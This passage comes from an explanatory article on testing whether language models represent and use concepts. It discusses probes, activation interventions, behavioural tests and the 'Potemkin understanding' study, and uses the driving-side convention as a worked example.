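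These results come only from probes, so they do not show that the model uses the force. In this simplified dataset, the force depends only on the planet's position, which the model receives as input. Erasing the force, or repeating the test with new tasks, would give better evidence.

### Correct definitions, wrong applications

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to apply them. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote a line that did not rhyme, and then correctly said that the line did not rhyme.

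The models gave correct definitions 94% of the time. The researchers then measured the "potemkin rate", which is how often a model misapplied a concept it had defined correctly. It was 55% for recognising examples and 40% for both writing and editing them. The rate for recognising examples is scaled so that random guessing scores 100%. Guessing would be wrong half the time, so a rate of 55% means that about 28% of the answers were wrong.

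The argument holds only if people who can define a concept seldom misapply it in these ways. That is doubtful for some concepts, since many students can define a Nash equilibrium but fail to find one. Some failures may also come from other weaknesses, since a model that represents words as tokens may have trouble recognizing rhymes even if it has the concept of a rhyme scheme. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may fail less often.

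A correct definition is weak evidence that a model can use a concept. A model might state that people in Japan drive on the left and then advise a pedestrian in Tokyo to look left first, although the nearest cars come from the right. Tests of the driving-side convention should include questions that depend on it without mentioning it.

### Can behaviour prove that a model has a concept?

Some philosophers object that no behaviour can prove that a system represents anything, because a large enough table of memorised answers could produce the same behaviour. *Representation in large language models* responds by looking inside the system as well. It proposes four conditions that are together enough for an internal state to represent a feature:

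- The state carries information about the feature.
- The system can make use of that information.
- Using it allows the system to behave reliably in ways that relate to the feature, even when circumstances change slightly.
- The state is part of the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

A probe tests the first condition, interventions test the second and fourth, and behavioural tests with varied inputs give evidence about the third. Each test can mislead on its own, but a memorised table is unlikely to pass all of them. Suppose a model has to make 20 kinds of driving decision in 160 countries. A table would need 3,200 answers. A model with a variable for the driving side would need 160 values, one per country, and 40 rules, one for each decision on each side. If changing one direction in the model's activations switches all 20 decisions for Kenya, a memorised table is a poor explanation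 of its behaviour.

This still doesn't prove that a model uses the concept, because researchers can test only some of the possible inputs. The model may use the concept on those inputs and a shortcut on others.

### Reading the tests together

The table combines the three kinds of evidence for "drives on the left" in a language model. The probe has to pass the controls described earlier, including exceptions such as Japan and the United States.

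| Probe for driving side | Changing the activations | Behaviour | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails at every layer tested | No direction for driving side to change | Same answers and same odds in both countries | Absent |
| Succeeds | Removing or reversing the direction has no effect | Answers and odds do not follow the convention | Encoded but unused |
| Succeeds | Shifts the odds of "left" and "right", but not the answer | Same answer in both countries, with different odds | Used but unexpressed |
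| Fails, or succeeds but the direction has no effect | Changing another feature, such as British rule, changes the answer | Correct in typical countries, wrong for the exceptions | Replaced by a shortcut |
| Succeeds | Changes many driving decisions and little else | Correct for the exceptions and in new tasks | Used and expressed |

Suppose a model gives the correct driving side for Kenya and France but answers that Japan drives on the right. A probe identifies the driving side for 11 of 12 exceptions like Japan, where British rule, or its absence, predicts the wrong side. Steering along several candidate directions for driving side doesn't change the model's answers, but steering along the direction for British rule does. The model is probably using British rule as a shortcut for driving side. Fine-tuning on a few exceptions might be enough to fix this, because the model already encodes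 the driving side. If the probe had failed as well, the engineers might first have to teach the model which side each country uses.

Some combinations of results suggest that a test has gone wrong. If the model answers correctly for all the exceptions but the probe fails, the probe may have been trained on the wrong distinction, as it was with black and white in Othello. If the probe succeeds and the model behaves correctly but erasing the concept has no effect, the model may have a redundant copy of the concept.

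The table also applies to driving policies, with steering decisions in place of words. The self-play policies that drove well in Singapore could have done so by following lane directions. Without a probe or an intervention, their behaviour fits both of the last two rows. The side-street test described earlier would help tell the two apart.
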